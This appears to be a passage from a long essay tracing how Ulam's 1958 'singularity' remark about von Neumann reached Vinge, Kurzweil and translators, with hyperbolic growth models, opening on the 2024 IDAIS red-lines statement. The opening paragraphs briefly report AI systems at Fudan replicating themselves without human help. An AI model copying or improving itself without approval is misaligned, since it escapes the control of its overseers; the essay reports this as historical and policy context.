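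The phrase "red line" in the Fudan title was already in use in Beijing. On 10 and 11 March 2024, nine months before the paper, the International Dialogues on AI Safety held their second meeting there. *AI Safety in China #13* reports that 24 experts signed a statement naming five red lines for AI: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, cyberattacks, deception and help with developing weapons. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) names the hosts as the Beijing Academy of AI and the Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI.

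Chinese and Western scientists signed the statement together, and the series had begun at Ditchley Park in England the previous October. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* cites as a precedent the cooperation between scientists and governments that helped to prevent nuclear war. In Beijing, Zeng, Guan and colleagues at the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese Academy of Sciences have written about red lines separately, connecting them with different conceptions of existential risk from AI.

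The statement groups replication and improvement together, as does the Fudan researchers' summary of the Asilomar principles. This is practical, since a system able to copy itself might also alter the copy. But the two dangers call for different precautions. Limiting the number of computers a system can reach would slow its multiplication but might do little to stop a single system from redesigning itself on the hardware it already has.

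DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* reports that the statement's red line rules out any AI that can copy or improve itself unless people both explicitly approve and help. This restriction applies even if a system never uses the ability. The systems at Fudan had permission, because the researchers told them to replicate, but they still crossed the line because they did not need help.

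## The singularity remark and how it reached other languages

Every quotation of the singularity remark comes from one sentence in Ulam's 1958 memoir, usually at second or third hand. The sentence mentions neither intelligent machines nor self-reproducing ones, but many readers know it as an early prediction that artificial intelligence would overtake humanity. This reading comes mainly from the American mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who quoted the sentence in 1993.

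### Ulam's sentence in its setting

Ulam wrote that one conversation with von Neumann had centred on "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in "the mode of human life". These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". Ulam did not say where or when the conversation took place, and the two men had known each other for about 25 years.

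The wording of the singularity remark is Ulam's. He put quotation marks around von Neumann's words elsewhere on the page, including in the sentence just before, but not around this remark. He was also summarising a conversation with von Neumann, so it is uncertain which of them first spoke of a singularity. Still, the passage is about von Neumann's opinions, and Ulam is unlikely to have included an idea that was only his own.

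Ulam had written the singularity sentence by 30 December 1957, when he sent a draft to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the institute in Princeton where von Neumann had been a professor. Ulam explained that he had written the draft in haste to meet a deadline, and Oppenheimer replied that he "would not change a word" (Oppenheimer and Ulam 1958). Ulam still made some changes before publication. For example, the draft said that von Neumann admired certain colleagues for their "divination" of new truths, and Ulam changed the word to "intuition". He did not change the singularity sentence.

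In the memoir, the singularity sentence follows a remark about the value of mathematics. Von Neumann feared that civilisation might come to care less about abstract science, and Ulam quotes him as saying that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". The "human affairs" that could not continue may therefore have included science itself. Ulam turns next to von Neumann's sense of humour. Three pages later, he describes automata as a new branch of mathematics that von Neumann did not live to develop.

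"Essential singularity" is also a term in complex analysis for a point near which a function behaves extremely irregularly. The function e^(1/z) has one at z = 0. It grows without limit as z approaches zero through positive numbers and shrinks toward zero as z approaches through negative numbers. In this sense, the remark would mean that nobody can tell from the approach what lies ahead, rather than that progress will become infinite.

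Ulam's other remarks make the technical meaning of "essential" more likely, though he may have meant the word in its everyday sense. He went on to say that von Neumann liked to comment on history and society in a mathematician's language. On the same page he wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", a term from the same branch of mathematics for extending a function beyond the region where it is known.

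Ulam praised the forecasts von Neumann made before and during the Second World War, but added that von Neumann had then wrongly expected another calamity almost at once. Ulam suspected that he took too rational a view of history. Since the conversation about the singularity is undated, it could have been about nuclear war.

### Von Neumann's essay of 1955

The best guide to what von Neumann meant is his own essay, *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955), which argued that technology was heading for a crisis because the Earth was too small. He wrote it for a 1955 series in which the magazine *Fortune* asked prominent Americans, including Chief Justice Earl Warren, to imagine the next 25 years. The Free Press gives the title of the series as "The Fabulous Future: America in 1980" and singles out von Neumann's contribution, which was less cheerful, as different from the rest.

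He starts from the fact that human reactions and habits set the pace of most activities. Faster transport and communication had therefore mostly let people operate over a larger area in the same time. An office whose orders must arrive within a day can manage a circle of about 8,000 square kilometres if its messenger travels 50 kilometres a day. A messenger ten times as fast increases this to almost 800,000 square kilometres, and another tenfold increase in speed brings it to about 75 million, an area equal to half the Earth's land. At 20,000 kilometres a day, the messenger can reach any point on the globe, and further speed adds no territory.

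Until the early twentieth century, according to von Neumann, this expansion had absorbed the tensions that technology created, but now there was no room left to expand. He specified that the limit applied to this safety factor, not to technological progress itself. In the essay, nothing becomes infinite, but progress keeps accelerating in a space that has stopped growing, and countries become able to harm one another at any distance.

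His main examples were nuclear weapons and control of the climate. He thought people might soon be able to melt ice sheets by spreading thin layers of coloured matter on them, and that the consequences would tie nations together more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war had. Computers play a smaller part. He described machines with as many as 10,000 vacuum tubes and expected them to control factories and help with economic planning. He called progress in handling information "explosive", but did not predict that computers would become intelligent or design their successors.

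By 1955 von Neumann had worked out how a machine could reproduce and had conjectured the complexity threshold, so he could have connected such machines with accelerating progress. He did not make that connection in his essay on accelerating progress for a business magazine. This is strong evidence that the conversation Ulam remembered was about technology in general, although von Neumann may have been bolder with a friend than in the magazine.

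Von Neumann rejected banning dangerous technologies. He argued that useful and harmful techniques were too closely connected, and that even military secrecy seldom worked for more than about five years. A ban would have to be worldwide, and an authority capable of enforcing it could exist only if nations had already solved their main problems. He preferred abolishing war but doubted that fear would bring this about. The remaining option, in his view, was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", along with new political institutions.

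The ending, reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, comes closest to Ulam's sentence. Von Neumann wrote there that even small technological changes transform political and social relationships, that nobody can work out these transformations in advance, and that most first guesses about them are wrong. This fits Ulam's phrase "human affairs, as we know them". But von Neumann also thought that humanity would probably come through, as it had before, while Ulam's sentence contains no such reassurance.

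The essay contains predictions that readers can check. Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity's greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018) reprinted it with comments in the margin. The blogger agreed with the essay about information, but pointed out that energy had not become free within a few decades and that scientists still could not predict the effects of intervening in the climate. Ulam's sentence, by contrast, gives no date and names no technology, so no event can refute it and people can easily apply it to whatever technology they most fear or hope for.

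### Infinity, exponential growth and the intelligence explosion

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The function 1/x has one at zero, where it becomes infinite, but a curve can also have one at a sharp corner, where it stays finite. Vinge likewise defined a singularity in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) as a place where some regularity is lost, and added that nothing there has to be infinite.

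Exponential growth has no singularity, because a quantity that doubles every year still has a finite value on every date. Ray Kurzweil based his forecasts on this kind of growth. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns (Part 1)* (2001), he estimated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Steady doubling gives a total of this size. If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, a century contains about 14,800 years' worth at the starting rate.

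A forecaster who uses an exponential curve to date the singularity must choose which level counts as a singularity, and the date depends on that choice. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, he expects the singularity by 2045, when people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. If a capacity doubles every year, it takes 30 years to grow a billionfold, but only 20 to grow a millionfold.

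Critics have often accepted the connection between the singularity and exponential growth. In *Singular Simplicity*, the German philosopher Nordmann (2008) described the singularity as the logical conclusion of exponential growth and called the story simple and wrong. Doubts about whether exponential trends will last are a serious problem for Kurzweil but matter less for Ulam's sentence, which describes accelerating progress without specifying a curve.

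Good's intelligence explosion is a causal claim, that each machine designs a more intelligent successor. Whether this produces a mathematical singularity depends on the timing. If every machine takes two years to design its successor, the process has no final date and so no singularity. If the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as its predecessor, an unlimited number of generations would fit into four years. That would be a mathematical singularity, though physical limits would stop the process earlier.

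Someone can therefore believe in an intelligence explosion without believing that anything becomes infinite. A reader who accepts Ulam's sentence has to believe only that technology will make human life unrecognisable, and can do so without expecting intelligent machines.

### How Vinge and Kurzweil carried the remark

Ulam's memoir first appeared in a mathematical journal. A second printing, Ulam (1982), in *Biographies [John von Neumann, 1903-1957]*, brought it to historians of computing. Its abstract praises the account of von Neumann's life and achievements but doesn't suggest that the memoir contains a prediction. Bibliographies usually list Ulam's 1986 collection *Science, Computers, and People* as another reprint. That book also contains a different essay on mathematics and computing, Ulam (1986), in *Von Neumann*, so a citation of the book without a page number doesn't show that someone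 had read the memoir.

Vinge used the word "singularity" before he is known to have quoted Ulam. In a short *Omni* piece in January 1983, he compared the arrival of superhuman intelligence to the centre of a black hole, which physicists call a singularity. The well-known passage does not mention von Neumann. Vinge could have seen the memoir by then, but he did not need it to arrive at the word.

Ten years later, Vinge (1993) presented the remark as a forerunner of his own idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come about through computers, large networks, closer links between people and computers, or biology. He called the event a singularity because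 existing models of the world would stop working at that point. He wrote that very few people had seen it coming in the 1950s, then quoted Ulam's sentence in full, followed by Good's description of the intelligence explosion.

Vinge noticed the difference, commenting that von Neumann "is still thinking of normal progress", whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the matter. Without it, he expected only a surplus of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. In 2005 he again distinguished his idea from Ulam's notion that progress might become incomprehensibly rapid. His caution had limited effect because the essay's order suggests a single line of thought from von Neumann to Good to Vinge.

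Vinge also introduced two details that help to trace later quotations. He wrote that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", although Ulam had not quoted him as using it. He also listed the memoir's title as "Tribute to John von Neumann", but the actual title is just von Neumann's name and dates. An author who repeats the false title probably took the reference from Vinge or from someone who copied him. Dating the conversation to the 1950s also points to Vinge, since that is when Ulam published it, not necessarily when it took place.

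Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the remark to a much larger public. Early in the book he quotes it as something von Neumann said, though his endnote, which uses the false title, correctly calls it Ulam's paraphrase. Kurzweil then takes von Neumann's observation about acceleration to mean that human progress is exponential, and uses it to support his own law of progress. Ulam had written only "accelerating", and many curves accelerate without being exponential.

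Vinge's and Ray Kurzweil's readerships overlapped. *What is the Singularity?*, on a site devoted to Kurzweil, reproduces Vinge's essay, so a visitor could find Ulam's sentence there with Vinge's commentary.

Ideas also travelled into English. Vinge's list of sources begins with a novel by the Swedish physicist Hannes Alfvén, first published in Stockholm in 1966 under the pen name Olof Johannesson and translated as *The Tale of the Big Computer*. Vinge counted it among the works that had spread awareness of the coming upheaval.

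### What translators did to the sentence

The earliest version in another language confirmed so far is Czech. Vinge (1998), in *Singularita*, is Jan Kučera's translation of the 1993 essay, made forty years after the memoir. In Russian, the magazine *Kompyuterra* published a translation in 2004. A later one by M. Levin opens the Moscow collection Vinge (2019), in *Singulyarnost*. Put back into English, Kučera's and Levin's versions of the sentence differ from Ulam's at several points:

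| Ulam, 1958 | Czech, 1998 | Russian, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| "One conversation" | One conversation | Our conversation |
| "gives the appearance of approaching" | suggests the approach of | testifying to the approach of |
| "some essential singularity" | a fundamental singularity | a substantial singularity |
| "could not continue" | will not be able to continue | will no longer be able to continue |

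Ulam had written that a singularity appeared to be approaching. In both the Czech and Russian translations, the acceleration becomes evidence that one is coming, and "could not" becomes a statement about the future. The mathematical joke, if there was one, is also lost, because neither translator used the established mathematical term for an essential singularity. These changes are all small and defensible, but together they make the sentence more like a prediction.

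Two English versions of Vinge's essay are in circulation, and the differences between them show which one each translator used. In the original, Ulam is number 27 in the list of sources and von Neumann is "still" thinking of normal progress. The other version numbers Ulam 28 and omits "still". Kučera's Czech translation matches the second version on both points. Levin's has 27 and a word meaning "all the same", apparently a misunderstanding of "still", so Levin did not work from the Czech or from the text Kučera used. Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok has a copy of the second version, so students in Thailand could read the remark in English.

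The publisher of the Russian collection presents Vinge's essay as one of the most frequently mentioned works on artificial intelligence in 25 years, and the library code printed in the book is the one for artificial intelligence. A Russian reader who finds von Neumann's remark on the book's ninth page has good reason to think he was talking about AI, unless they pay attention to Vinge's comment on the next page.

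Hungarian readers also encountered the singularity as news about intelligent machines. SG's *2020 utan lesz okosabb a gep nalunk* ("After 2020 the machine will be smarter than us") introduces an interview with Vinge. He was 62 at the time, which dates the article to about 2007. According to the article, Vinge thought exponential growth would lead to a point with unforeseeable consequences. His essay relies on a steady trend in computer hardware, but the article's summary makes exponential growth sound like the whole idea.

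A copy of the English Wikipedia article *Technological singularity* on a Budapest university's server defines the singularity as runaway growth caused by artificial superintelligence, then names von Neumann as the first person to use the concept in a technological context. Each statement has some basis, but readers who take them together are likely to conclude that von Neumann predicted superintelligence. Ropolyi, who edited von Neumann's selected writings in Hungarian, also referred to the English Wikipedia for the connection with the singularity. The remark had thus reached Budapest through an American's recollection, an American novelist and the English Wikipedia.

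The French case is the clearest example of someone reading AI into von Neumann's words. The anti-technology group Pièces et main d'œuvre published *Pourrons-nous survivre à la technologie ?*, Annie Gouilleux's translation of the *Fortune* essay (von Neumann, 1955). In a furious preface dated 1 October 2019, the group says that people regard von Neumann as the "father" of the hydrogen bomb, game theory, computer architecture and even the technological singularity. It defines the singularity as the theory that technology develops exponentially and that "intelligent machines" will surpass humanity, though neither idea appears in the essay.

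The preface also says that von Neumann's only solution was more technology and peace through fear of mutual destruction. In fact, he doubted fear would be enough and put his hopes in political change and good judgement. The group could fairly object that he refused to consider giving up any technology.

Gouilleux's French translation contains errors that could help identify its readers. It gives von Neumann's machines 10,000 magnetic cores instead of possibly more than 100,000, changes his vacuum tubes to cathode-ray tubes, and describes "explosive" progress in information as phenomenal. A French author who repeats the figure of 10,000 cores has almost certainly used this translation.

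Kurzweil's book supplied another route. The titles of its foreign editions, translated here into English, show what publishers thought would interest their readers:

| Language | Year | Title |
|---|---|---|
| French | 2007 | Humanity 2.0 |
| Japanese | 2007 | The Birth of the Post-Human |
| Chinese | 2011 | The Singularity Approaches |
| German | 2013 | Humanity 2.0: The Singularity Approaches |
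| Polish | 2013 | The Singularity Is Coming |
| Hungarian | 2013 | On the Threshold of the Singularity |

In 2007 the French and Japanese publishers avoided the word "singularity" on the cover, and the Japanese subtitle refers to computers surpassing human intelligence. By 2013 publishers were using the word to market a book in German, Polish and Hungarian. The Polish edition uses *osobliwość*, the mathematical term for a singularity, which also means "peculiarity" and so preserves some of the ambiguity in Ulam's phrase.

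Library catalogues may miss some translations of Vinge's essay. The notice at its head allowed anyone to translate and distribute the whole text, so enthusiasts could put a version on the web without a publisher. A contributor to the Russian technology site Habr likewise posted a translation of Kurzweil's 2001 essay there.

### Could anyone have quoted Ulam earlier?

For forty years, a European could have translated the sentence directly from the memoir. Mathematicians in Warsaw and Moscow certainly knew Ulam's work. Beebe's (2026) bibliography of Ulam lists Russian translations of a paper and a book of mathematical problems, published in 1963 and 1964. Ulam also published a long study with Paul Stein in a Warsaw mathematical series in 1964. In 1959 he had reviewed a Polish textbook in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, which had printed the memoir the year before, so Polish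 mathematicians had good reason to look at the journal.

An early quotation of the singularity remark is most likely to be in a biography of von Neumann. Yu. A. Danilov, who had translated the Hixon lecture into Russian, published a short one in Moscow in 1981. Two years later Tamás Legendi, the designer of cellular processors in Szeged, co-edited a German volume on von Neumann's life and work. Either book could have used Ulam's memoir, one of the best sources available. If either quotes the remark, it would have reached Russian or German readers before Vinge connected it with AI, and its wording would show how people understood it without his influence.

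Lem is a less promising candidate. He came from Lwów, as Ulam did, and in the 1960s he wrote at length about the acceleration of science. But the bibliography in the English edition of *Summa Technologiae* does not list Ulam's memoir, and anyone following science at the time could have noticed the acceleration without reading it.

### A curve that produces a date

Some European writers did predict that history would reach a limit, and they had a curve to support them. Its simplest form is the hyperbola

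x = C/(T − t)

where x is the size of something at time t, C is a constant, and T is a fixed date. As t approaches T, the denominator approaches zero and x grows without limit. If x is the world's population in billions, and C = 200 and T = 2025, the formula gives these results:

| Year | Years left until 2025 | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 200 | 1 | about 1.1 |
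| 1925 | 100 | 2 | about 2 |
| 1975 | 50 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 25 | 8 | 6.2 |
| 2015 | 10 | 20 | 7.5 |
| 2025 | 0 | no value | 8.2 |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the first takes 100 years, the second 50 and the third 25. The intervals add up to 200 years, so infinitely many doublings would fit in before 2025. With exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many would take forever.

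Differentiating the formula gives the speed of growth as x²/C, so the percentage growth rate rises with population, from 0.5 per cent a year at one billion to 2 per cent at four billion. One possible explanation is that more people produce more inventions, which make it possible to support more people.

Two observations are enough to calculate the date. If x₁ is the value in year t₁ and x₂ the value in year t₂, then

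T = (x₂t₂ − x₁t₁)/(x₂ − x₁)

Populations of one billion in 1825 and two billion in 1925 give T = 2025. If the 1825 population was instead 1.1 billion, the date moves to 2047. The formula produces a date from any two figures that show growth, even if the growth isn't hyperbolic, so getting a date is not evidence that something will happen then.

The most famous such date comes from "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", an article that Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in *Science* in 1960. They fitted estimates of world population over about two thousand years to a curve very close to the one above, with T = 2026.87. The day was also the birthday of von Foerster, a Vienna-born cyberneticist with a sense of humour. The curve requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising, but the actual rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and has fallen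 since.

Von Foerster had plenty of opportunity to learn about von Neumann's ideas. He joined the University of Illinois in 1949, the year von Neumann lectured there on automata, and edited the proceedings of the cybernetics conferences whose early meetings von Neumann had attended. The article contains one idea from von Neumann, but it is from game theory. It suggests that people who communicate can form coalitions, until humanity is like a single player in a game against nature. The date comes from the population figures, and Ulam's sentence would have contributed nothing to the calculation.

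One commentator in *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* observed that "a simple resistive term" can remove any singularity, because nothing works perfectly and something always holds growth back. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitsa had done something similar for population in the 1990s. He replaced the hyperbola's speed of growth, C/(T − t)², with

C/((T − t)² + τ²)

where τ is about 42 years, a time related to the length of a human life. Long before T, the extra term makes almost no difference, and the population follows the hyperbola. Near T it prevents the denominator from reaching zero. With C at about 186 billion, growth peaks at roughly 105 million people a year and the population eventually levels off at about 14 billion. Kapitsa's date, about 2007, marks the middle of a transition and not the end of anything.

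Kapitsa knew and cited von Foerster's work, so his curve comes from the population paper, and he did not need Ulam for it. His use of the word "singularity" is not evidence that he drew on Ulam, since any physicist would use it for a quantity that becomes infinite.

### When history itself speeds up

The French philosopher François Meyer had the idea of an accelerating history before Ulam's memoir appeared. He published *L'accélération évolutive* ("Evolutionary Acceleration") in 1947 and developed the argument in *Problématique de l'évolution* in 1954. He treated human technology as a continuation of biological evolution and tried to measure how both had sped up. In 1975 he and the computer scientist Jacques Vallée returned to the subject in an English article on long-term growth. Meyer could not have first got the idea from Ulam's memoir, and nothing suggests that he heard the remark earlier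 through private contact with von Neumann or Ulam.

The Russian historian Igor Diakonoff, a specialist in the ancient Near East, divided the human past into eight phases in *Puti istorii* (1994), published in English as *The Paths of History*. The first lasted at least 30,000 years, and the next six about 7,000, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000, 300 and a little over 100. He could not yet say how long the eighth would last. He called the acceleration exponential and wrote that the curve must end in a vertical line, or a point, which he called a singularity.

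A sequence of shrinking periods behaves more like the hyperbola than like exponential growth. If each phase is a third as long as the previous one, a phase of 100 years is followed by phases of about 33, 11 and 4 years, and all the phases after the 100-year one together last only 50 years. The number of phases per year increases in proportion to 1/(T − t). Diakonoff's last few phases fit this pattern fairly well, but the middle ones do not, since 1,500 years is three quarters of 2,000 rather than a third.

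Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, turned such observations into a formula in the early 2000s. He listed about twenty turning points from the origin of life to the present and found that each interval was shorter than the one before by a factor of about 2.67. At that rate, the turning points converge around 2004. He built on Diakonoff and Kapitsa, who had both written in Russian about the acceleration of history. Panov concluded from the convergence that the pattern of evolution on Earth had to change, whether or not anyone built an intelligent machine.

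The weakness of these lists is that somebody has to choose the turning points. If a historian picks one event 10,000 years ago, one 1,000 years ago, one 100 years ago and one 10 years ago, the gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years. They shrink tenfold each time and converge exactly on the present, whatever the events were. People remember recent history in more detail, so they tend to choose this way. Panov's limit fell suspiciously close to the year he calculated it. Population figures are less open to this objection because nobody chooses which people to count, though estimates for the distant past are uncertain.

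In this group, only Diakonoff's use of the word "singularity" might suggest Ulam's influence. He wrote a year after Vinge's essay and could conceivably have heard of it. But he used the word in its ordinary mathematical sense, for a point on a graph, and based his argument on the length of historical phases. Panov's calculation needs a list of events and a ratio, and Ulam's memoir contains neither.

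Later writers combined the two lines. In 2018 the Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev fitted hyperbolas to Panov's list of turning points and to one that Kurzweil had used, and got limits of 2027 and 2029. By the time Alexei Turchin and Mikhail Batin published *Futurologiya* (2013), a Russian book whose subtitle asks whether the century will bring immortality or global catastrophe, both Vinge's essay and Panov's work were available in Russian. An author writing then could cite von Neumann as the originator of the whole subject without having seen the memoir. If an author gave the title "Tribute to John von Neumann" in a footnote, or dated the conversation to the 1950s, that would be a sign that the remark had come through Vinge or Kurzweil.
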